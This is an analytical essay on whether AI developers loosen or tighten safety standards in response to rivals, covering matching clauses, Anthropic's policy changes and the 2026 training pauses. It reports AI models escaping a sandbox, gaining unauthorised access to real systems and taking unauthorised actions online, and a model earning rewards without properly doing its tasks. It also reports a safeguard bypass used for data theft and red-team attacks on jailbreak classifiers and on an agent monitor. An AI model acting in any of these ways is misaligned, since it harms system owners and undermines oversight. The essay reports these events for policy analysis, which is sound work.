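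Red-teaming is even harder for users to notice. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic says it also doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. Users might have benefited from this work or been annoyed by the resulting filters, but they couldn't have told from using the model whether the testing had taken 100 hours or 1,000.

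Users also cannot see monitoring inside a company, but its cost is better known. In August 2026, while pausing some training, OpenAI expanded the system that monitors its most capable models for misbehaviour. The system reads a model's reasoning before the model acts and alerts staff to anything suspicious. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The monitoring covers all use of Astra, a then unreleased model, as well as training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

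The 20 per cent increase applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. If that is a tenth of its computing, total computing costs rise by 2 per cent, and if it is half, they rise by 10 per cent. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the share, though it has said that customers won't pay for the monitoring.

If OpenAI keeps to that, the monitoring affects customers only if it delays new models. Otherwise it is like the unseen red-teaming in the earlier model, which depends on the developer's own harm cost and not on the kink.

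### Where the comparison with price breaks down

Customers agree that a lower price is better, but they disagree about whether a stricter model is. *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 123 people in the United States and sorted them into three groups. The first saw high risks in chatbots and trusted them little, the second saw moderate risks but trusted them, and the third saw little risk and trusted them. The most frequent users tended to belong to the third group. If heavy users are also the ones who pay, a developer's best customers are the least likely to welcome more precaution. The sample was small, though, and frequent use may result from trust as well as cause it.

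Customers also know what they are paying, but even specialists struggle to check how safe a model is. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or the weaker model had answered their questions. Ordinary users are even less able to judge. They notice when a model refuses their own requests but not when it refuses a would-be bomb-maker, so they see the drawbacks of strictness far more often than the benefits. This probably makes strictness less popular than it would be if they could see both.

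Users may also think about safety only when something has gone wrong or a dispute reaches the news, whereas price affects them every month. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were in place before February 2026, but they led to more downloads only after a public fight. A developer that tightens its standards without publicity can't count on a similar increase.

The most important difference is that much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. In the week of the Pentagon dispute, Transformer also reported that a hacker had got around Claude's safeguards and used the model to steal 150 gigabytes of Mexican government data, including taxpayer and voter records. The people whose records he took couldn't respond by cancelling a subscription. A customer who uses Claude to write code could reasonably conclude that the theft didn't affect the product.

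People seem to care about such harms when they are asked as voters. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 6,799 likely voters in contested US districts and states. When the only choices were a ban on AI development or no regulation, 62 per cent of those in the House districts preferred the ban and 20 per cent preferred no regulation. When guardrails were offered as a third option, voters strongly preferred them. An advocacy group's poll calls for some scepticism, but people can consistently want a rule that restrains everyone while buying the less restrictive product. A single customer who switches to a stricter model bears the whole inconvenience and prevents almost none of the harm.

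A choice experiment could measure how much strictness users would accept for a lower price. Researchers show people several imaginary products that differ in price and features, ask which they would buy, and use many such choices to estimate what each feature is worth to them. Lee and Yang (2026) registered one, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, with about 5,000 American adults making ten choices each. The registration lists no results. The assistants vary in provider, performance, access and monthly fee, but not safety, so the results may not put a price on strictness even when they appear. If some of the imaginary assistants refused one request in 20 and others one in 100, the same method would directly estimate how much less users would pay for a stricter assistant.

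Such an experiment would need to separate different kinds of customer:

- **Businesses** often pay more for a model they trust. Aubakirova and colleagues found heavy use of expensive models for important work. But a business may object to what comes with a safeguard. Fable 5's safeguards required Anthropic to keep all requests and answers for 30 days, which Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* treats as a risk for buyers. Some independent testers withheld their own confidential questions for the same reason.
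- **Hobbyists** are more sensitive to price and more likely to use downloadable models, where they can choose or remove the restrictions themselves. A developer that tightens has probably lost many of them already.
- **Parents** choose on behalf of someone else and would bear some of the harm themselves, so they have more reason than most to pay for strictness. Neither the OpenRouter data nor the survey by Awan and colleagues identifies them, so this remains a guess.

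A developer can set different safety standards for different users. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and gave approved security organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Shops similarly offer discounts to particular customers. A developer that exempts the professionals who mind a restriction most can be stricter with everyone else and lose fewer customers.

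### Does tightening lose customers?

The evidence for the second test is weak for refusals. Users dislike false positives, and some send fewer requests to a model that produces many. But nobody has published a count of customers who left Fable 5 because of its safeguards, and the Pentagon dispute shows that keeping a restriction can attract people when it doesn't get in their way. Restrictions are most likely to reduce demand when they interrupt common paid work, such as coding. Even then, multi-homing and switches to a weaker model keep the reduction smaller than the one a noticeable price rise would cause.

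The test also requires a developer to lose more customers by tightening alone than it would if everyone tightened together. The leading developers have never all tightened at once, so there is no such case to compare with Fable 5. The survey answers about price make the difference plausible, since more people said they would switch chatbots than give up AI. But someone who would switch to save $5 a month might not switch over an occasional refusal.

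A longer evaluation delays a model's release, which probably loses the developer some future customers, because people adopt new models quickly and early users tend to stay. The size of the loss must depend on how good the developer's current model is and what rivals release in the meantime. The OpenRouter studies didn't compare a delayed model with one released on time. The kinked demand curve doesn't apply to red-teaming and internal monitoring, because users can't see them. Users have no reason to leave when a developer does more of either, and a developer that does less won't gain users.

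## When one developer loosens, do the others follow?

At least six AI companies have written rules that could let them lower their safeguards if a rival's are weaker, but there is no public sign that any has used those rules. Developers have often loosened the same precaution within months of each other. In most of those cases they were under the same outside pressure, so the timing can't show that one copied another.

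### Rules that refer to rivals

A matching clause is a passage in a safety framework that allows or requires a developer to adjust its safeguards to those of its rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) collects these clauses for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk from competitors' models.

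The clauses rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is a rival's model, a developer that releases an equally capable and equally unprotected model may add hardly any risk, even if both models are dangerous.

Anthropic's first framework, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

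In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower one, under which it may lower its protection against model theft if publicly available models with weaker security can do much the same things.

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, remain more protective than the rival, and share information showing that it is. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing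 a model it rated a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

The other three companies were vaguer. Meta treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival had an equally capable one. Microsoft compares its models with tools people already have, including downloadable models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

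Anthropic widened its clause in October 2024, four companies published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. This sequence is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because only Google DeepMind and OpenAI changed an existing framework after Anthropic did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no stricter version to loosen. They were publishing their first frameworks, as they had promised to do before a summit in Paris that February. Google DeepMind didn't justify its change in detail, and OpenAI gave a general argument about risk.

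### Could a matching clause deter loosening?

A developer's public promise to match its rivals if they loosen their safety standards can discourage them from loosening, much as a shop that promises to match any price gives its competitors less reason to cut theirs. In the earlier worked example, a developer with an own harm cost (*H*) of 4.5 gains 3.5 by loosening if its rivals ignore the move, but loses 1.5 if they all follow. If it has read in their frameworks that they would follow, it has a reason not to loosen first.

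A developer with an *H* of 1 gains 2 by loosening even if all the others follow, so the clauses would not stop it. Unfortunately, a developer that cares little about harm is also the most likely to trigger the clauses.

The clauses are also much weaker than a promise, because the companies wrote only that they "might" or "could" adjust, and only for a few extreme dangers. OpenAI ruled out lowering its safeguards all the way to a rival's level. Suppose its safeguards stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60 per cent. If its other conditions held, OpenAI could not go down to 60 per cent, but it could go down to 61 and give up nearly all of its lead.

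In the kinked demand model, when a rival loosens its safety standards, a developer follows to keep its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI give a different reason for following. They argue that their safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous user can go elsewhere, which would be true even if no customer ever switched. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about falling behind, since safeguards take time and money, but no framework gives this as a reason.

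If the companies are right, *H* may fall when a rival loosens, which would make matching more attractive. Liability could instead raise *H*. A company that recognised a danger and guarded against it, then removed the safeguard because a competitor had, could hardly claim in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Some courts would hold every mine liable, even though he would still have become ill if any one of them had taken precautions.

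### GovAI's objections

To apply a matching clause properly, a developer has to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival has protected it. Developers find it hard to judge capability even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Judging a rival's safeguards is harder, because companies keep some of them secret and others don't show in how the model behaves. A developer that underestimates a rival's safeguards will loosen its own in response to a weakness that doesn't exist.

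The developer must also be right that loosening its standards leaves total risk about the same. For deliberate misuse, this requires that criminals know about the laxer model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. Someone planning an attack may never have heard of the laxer model and may already be using the better-known one.

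The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose a lax chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million. If its developer has 50 million users, 50 people receive such advice. If a rival with 500 million users adopts the same standard, 500 more people receive it, even though a lax chatbot was already available. The risk of losing control also adds up across models. Two models that each have a 1 per cent chance of escaping together carry about twice the risk of one.

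Small increases in risk can accumulate. If developers dismiss a 5 per cent increase as too small to matter, ten such increases in a row raise the total risk by 63 per cent. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster version, in which one company loosens its standards and prompts all the others to do the same at once. They point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade its regulator to accept lower safety on the grounds that a competitor had killed more people.

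These are good reasons for developers not to follow a rival that loosens its standards, but they are weaker evidence of whether developers do follow. But a developer can only match what it can see, so if matching happens at all, it should be most common for refusals, which anyone can test, and least common for red-teaming and evaluation time.

### The clauses in 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would "evolve" its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during testing. There was also early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought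 a framework dating mostly from December 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building. Rivals' safeguards were not among the reasons given, and the changes OpenAI described made its precautions stricter.

OpenAI was still working on the new rules in late September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The April 2025 clause therefore seems to have remained in force through the summer, when OpenAI had its first model at the level where the clause matters most. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and described the stronger safeguards it required. If OpenAI had lowered its standards to match a rival's, it would have had to announce the change, and it doesn't appear to have done so.

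Google DeepMind would be harder to check. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote from its framework don't require it to announce a change, so it could lower its security without outsiders finding out.

Anthropic replaced its clause in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, still lets the company justify going ahead with a model partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' models pose. If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain what it knows about rivals' safeguards and how this affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the decision needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The risk reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months are probably the best place to look for the first use of a matching argument.

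### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The larger change in version 3.0 was that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own. The company had committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protection against theft by the most capable states moved from Anthropic's own requirements to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

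Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, in which every company would do better if all were careful, but a company that is careful alone loses. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also told Transformer that a company that had stopped building frontier models would have no credibility when warning about their risks.

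Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in a post accompanying the policy. It said its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said American politics had turned against regulation. Finally, it said one company might not be able to build the strictest safeguards, citing a report by RAND, a research organisation, that describes the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

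Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said the old policy pressured the people assessing a model to play down what it could do. Declaring that the model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to add very costly safeguards or stop. This reason for the change has little to do with competitors.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause very likely, and the promise to pause had always been conditional because of the matching clause. They would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep. They also valued the new risk reports, although Anthropic still largely grades its own work.

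Their most useful observation is that Anthropic's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict future safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. Now it begins with weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies may lead to much the same result when Anthropic knows what its rivals are doing. When it doesn't know, it stays at its starting point, which is now weaker. Rivals' safeguards are so hard to assess that this will often happen, so the change is bigger than it looks.

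Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that Anthropic's logic made sense on its own terms, but he objected to its repeated claim that it "cannot" make such commitments alone. He thought "will not" was more accurate. His objection seems fair for pauses, though not for the highest level of security. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks that summer without waiting for other developers, so a short pause is at least possible.

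### Was Anthropic matching anyone?

When one developer loosens its safety standards, the others probably do not follow. Anthropic wrote in its policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for what it expected rivals to do. The statement also suggests that Anthropic had never used its old matching clause.

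Kaplan's remark is about speed, and a rival can move faster without loosening its safeguards. OpenAI had given itself room to adjust ten months earlier, but Anthropic already had a similar clause by then, so it had no need to match OpenAI's change. Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

Anthropic gave up a promise to tighten alone in the future. More dangerous models would have required stricter safeguards or a pause, and Anthropic no longer wanted to be bound by this if its rivals weren't. In the kinked demand curve, tightening alone corresponds to raising a price alone. The episode therefore supports the theory's claim that rivals won't match a price rise, rather than the claim at issue here, that they will match a price cut.

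The situation also somewhat resembles the price-war cycle in Maskin and Tirole's model, where each firm undercuts because it expects the other to undercut anyway. If rivals took Anthropic's change as evidence that nobody would pause, and weakened their own policies, Anthropic's expectation would have been partly self-fulfilling. Williams and Freund worried about this because many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They thought others might use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

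The July 2026 review also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta over such pledges. OpenAI made its change before Anthropic did, so it can't have been responding to Anthropic, and its next major step, in August, was to slow its training. Showing that Google DeepMind or Meta followed Anthropic would require evidence that they made their changes after February 2026 and because Anthropic had.

### Loosening at about the same time

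The most tempting examples of matching are in ordinary product decisions, where developers can see each other's moves immediately.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual report on its safety tests, which it published about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. Google said its release was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both companies were releasing models quickly that spring, and each had its own reason to save time.

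**Political topics.** In February 2025 OpenAI revised its guidelines for model behaviour to put more emphasis on intellectual freedom, including on controversial subjects. In April Meta announced that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 per cent of questions on contested political and social topics, down from 7 per cent for an earlier model. Meta also compared Llama 4's political lean with that of xAI's Grok, so it was watching a rival. But a US administration that objected to "woke" AI had taken office in January, which gave every American developer a reason to move in this direction.

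Grok began making pictures of politicians and other public figures in August 2024. OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to do the same in March 2025, but let public figures opt out. It said it was moving from blanket refusals towards preventing specific harms. If OpenAI had been losing customers over this, it would probably have moved sooner than seven months after Grok.

**Sexual content.** In July 2025 xAI introduced a flirtatious animated companion. In October Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI missed that date. He said new tools for handling mental health problems made it safe to relax the rules, and OpenAI wanted to treat adults like adults. This may be the best candidate for a developer matching a rival's looser standard, because closed models were losing share of roleplay use on OpenRouter over the same months. But Altman didn't give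 that as a reason, and OpenAI could have wanted those customers whatever xAI did.

Anthropic's pricing is a clearer example of matching. The company backed away from charging separately for Claude Fable 5 once OpenAI had a cheaper model. No developer has loosened a safety standard so closely after a rival did, in the same product and with so few other explanations.

The reversed bans on military use are an especially poor test of imitation, because the four companies shared a customer whose demands could also explain the reversals. Separating the two explanations would require a developer that loosened its policy despite having no interest in government contracts.

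### Loosening that rivals did not copy

OpenAI's April 2025 framework no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Fortune reported that the company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations. According to The Decoder, the dangers the new framework tracked were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

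At least one leading rival, Google DeepMind, didn't follow OpenAI's loosening and later added manipulation to its own framework. OpenAI has also partly reversed course, seemingly because of the law. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, which includes harmful manipulation among its risk categories.

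xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 the next month, it published a detailed report on the same day. If leaving out the report had given xAI an advantage that worried OpenAI, this was a good opportunity to copy it.

Microsoft also declined to follow OpenAI on erotica. Within ten days of Altman's announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said the company would not offer it. Microsoft sells largely to businesses, so it would lose few customers by refusing. This is consistent with the kinked demand model, in which a rival follows only if it would otherwise lose substantial business, but it also means that one developer can loosen its standards without the whole industry following.

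The refusal tests from May 2026 suggest something similar about more serious dangers. Gemini and several other models refused hardly any of the hazardous virology questions, so Anthropic could have argued that its own refusals no longer protected anyone. Instead it released Fable 5 in June with broad biology filters, which it narrowed in August, as it had promised at launch. One set of tests can't show whether Gemini had ever been stricter, so this is evidence that Anthropic tolerates laxer rivals, which isn't quite the same as ignoring a rival's decision to loosen.

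### The result of the third test

The third test was whether developers loosen their standards because a rival has, and the evidence that they do is weak. Some of the loosening in 2025 may have been imitation, particularly on sexual content and political topics, where developers can easily compare products. For the most dangerous capabilities, the companies have written down when they might follow a rival, but they don't seem to have acted on those provisions.

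A developer that loosened its standards to keep up with a competitor would probably give a more flattering reason, so internal documents might reveal more matching than public statements do. But hidden motives can't explain the cases in which rivals visibly left their standards unchanged.

The kink depends on what developers expect rivals to do, so it could exist even if rivals rarely match a loosening. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn of a "race to the bottom" in their frameworks, which shows that they think a loosening could spread. The theory requires developers to keep safeguards because they believe rivals would copy a removal, but neither company has given this as a reason for keeping one.

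If developers expect little matching, loosening becomes more tempting. In the earlier example, suppose they expect rivals to match 30 per cent of a loosening and 10 per cent of a tightening. The standard then doesn't change if *H* is between 6.5 and 7.5, compared with between 3 and 8 under full asymmetry. A developer with an *H* of 4.5 would have kept the standard if it expected rivals to match a loosening in full, but now it gains 2 by loosening first.

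## When one developer tightens, do the others follow?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their safety standards several times in 2026, sometimes within weeks of each other, but mostly in response to similar incidents or their own rules rather than to each other. The clearest case of matching involved an easy commitment. In September, Anthropic offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same that day. When Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model, OpenAI replied with proposals for the whole industry.

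| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations |
| July | More than 1,100 employees ask for ways to slow the whole industry |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra |
| 14 August | Anthropic says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses that it paused some training for several weeks |
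| 12 September | Anthropic offers access to outside evaluators, and OpenAI promises the same |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay and limits on releases |

### Tightening before the summer

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first, because the model was unusually good at hacking. In a cybersecurity plan that month, OpenAI instead emphasised "broadening access" to technologies that help people defend themselves, and said it expected advanced capabilities to spread quickly. By August, though, both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

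OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but its own models had also become better at hacking, and the government had intervened. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too.

Anthropic made other changes that spring for its own reasons, which it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while staff checked them, and they found problems with more than 10 per cent of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing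 most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work.

Customers therefore got fewer new features for a while, and Anthropic accepted this without any sign that rivals would do the same. It had good reason to, because theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) harms Anthropic first, and a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product. This means that *H*, the harm a developer does to itself by neglecting these precautions, is high. In the earlier worked example, a developer with an *H* above 8 tightens even if nobody follows.

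### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind.

The letter says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These statements are close to the belief that the kinked demand curve requires. But people who want coordination were more likely to sign, and the pressure they describe needn't come from customers, since a company may also fear that a less careful rival will reach a dangerous technology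 first.

Nolan reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Endorsing it did not commit either company to slowing down, so a developer kept at the shared standard by the kink could endorse it too.

### Two pauses in August

OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its models escaped from a sandbox (an isolated testing environment). This prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

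On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It slowed the model's development, as its own framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A week later, Anthropic said in a 186-page report that it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had described.

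OpenAI announced its pause four days after that. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and delayed GPT-4 for seven months (*OpenAI Paces the Frontier*), but it had never paused training over safety.

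When OpenAI paused training, it was not following Anthropic's public position, since Anthropic had just said it didn't need to pause. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI seems to have been following its own rules as well as responding to its own accident.

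The dates suggest that Anthropic did not pause its riskier reinforcement learning in response to OpenAI's announcement, although it disclosed the pause afterwards. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused this work on unreleased models for "several weeks" and had resumed most of it. If "several" means at least three, the pause began by 10 August, more than a week before OpenAI's announcement. A pause that began after the announcement could have lasted at most 13 days by 31 August.

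Anthropic was therefore probably pausing some of its training on 14 August, when it said it didn't need to pause its most capable models. Both can be true, because it stopped only some training tasks. But anyone who judged the companies by their statements that week would have thought they were moving in opposite directions, although both had tightened.

The kinked demand curve allows for this. If an accident raises every developer's *H* from 4.5 to 9, each gains by tightening alone, whatever it expects from the others. The accidents explain the pauses more simply than the July letter does, though Nolan notes that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. The letter contained no request for any company to pause by itself.

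OpenAI did influence Anthropic in another way. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to look for accidents of its own, and Anthropic learned from it that a sealed sandbox wasn't secure enough. But a developer could learn the same lesson about this shared danger from a university, so this isn't matching in the sense the kink requires. Anthropic may have come closer to matching in its publicity. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) set Anthropic's disclosure beside OpenAI's, and since Anthropic had already paused, it had little reason to let OpenAI take all the credit.

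### The offer of embedded evaluators

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement) and that a more capable group of AI agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

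Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as an employee and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Government supervisors already work similarly at banks. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

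Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. It also called on governments to require the same of other companies, so it wasn't relying on rivals to follow voluntarily.

OpenAI's Sam Altman replied the same day, calling the commitment to evaluators "a great idea" and writing that "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He also said that slowing down had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, so he may have been partly prepared for the proposal. Even so, this is the best example of matching, because he referred directly to what Anthropic had done and promised to copy it.

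Parekh reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed in public that day that the industry should slow down. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter. Agreeing that everyone should slow down is much easier than letting evaluators in, and such statements don't show what Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta did next.

OpenAI gave outsiders some access that autumn. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, and METR published the results on 22 October. The test was serious, but it was shorter and narrower than the continuing access Altman had promised. OpenAI had also brought in both organisations after the Hugging Face incident, so the test may have grown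 out of that work.

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators of its own. The arrangement takes staff time and requires a developer to give up some secrecy, but unless the evaluators find a problem, it doesn't make the model refuse more requests or delay its release. Customers therefore have little reason to leave. The kink should be weak here, and a rival can match the precaution without giving up customers it might otherwise have won.

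### The November delay

Anthropic then took a potentially more expensive step by delaying the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress was too slow.

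Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and had limited the use of one frontier model inside the company. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company would not use it for research into making AI more capable. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

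No rival had announced a comparable delay for Anthropic to match. Some of the extra caution may have come from Anthropic's own rules. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 19 November that the company had activated part of its safety policy. Critics had also become more hostile. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

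OpenAI responded within hours, but with a proposal for two safety principles that would apply to the whole industry (InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026)). It had published a new framework for managing safety throughout a model's life on 18 November, and its chief scientist had proposed a common measure of AI capability four days later. Both came before the announcement, so neither could have been a response to it. InfoQ also notes that Amodei credited OpenAI with having assessed the risks of training and using models internally since the summer, so Anthropic was acknowledging a rival's example on that precaution.

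It isn't clear how large a tightening the delay was. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which he expected to make up some of the lost time.

The forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this figure was slightly too low. He estimated that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

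Anthropic was also improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a METR estimate reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). If all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at this faster rate, the company would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it had at the old rate.

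LessWrong commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) disagreed about what the delay meant. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a trick. A third said Anthropic was moving staff away from making models more capable, which would be odd if the pause were only for show. He also thought it rational for Anthropic to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone.

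### Did tightening lose customers or money?

The known burdens of these steps are engineering time, computing power and delay. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total and didn't report losing customers. These burdens are part of the direct cost *c* in the earlier model, and they would discourage a developer from tightening even if no user could switch.

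The accidents themselves also cost money. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. About 62,500 people paying $20 a month would cover the higher figure in a year. This is one of the few parts of *H* that anyone has estimated, and it is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Lost trust and the threat of new laws could cost far more.

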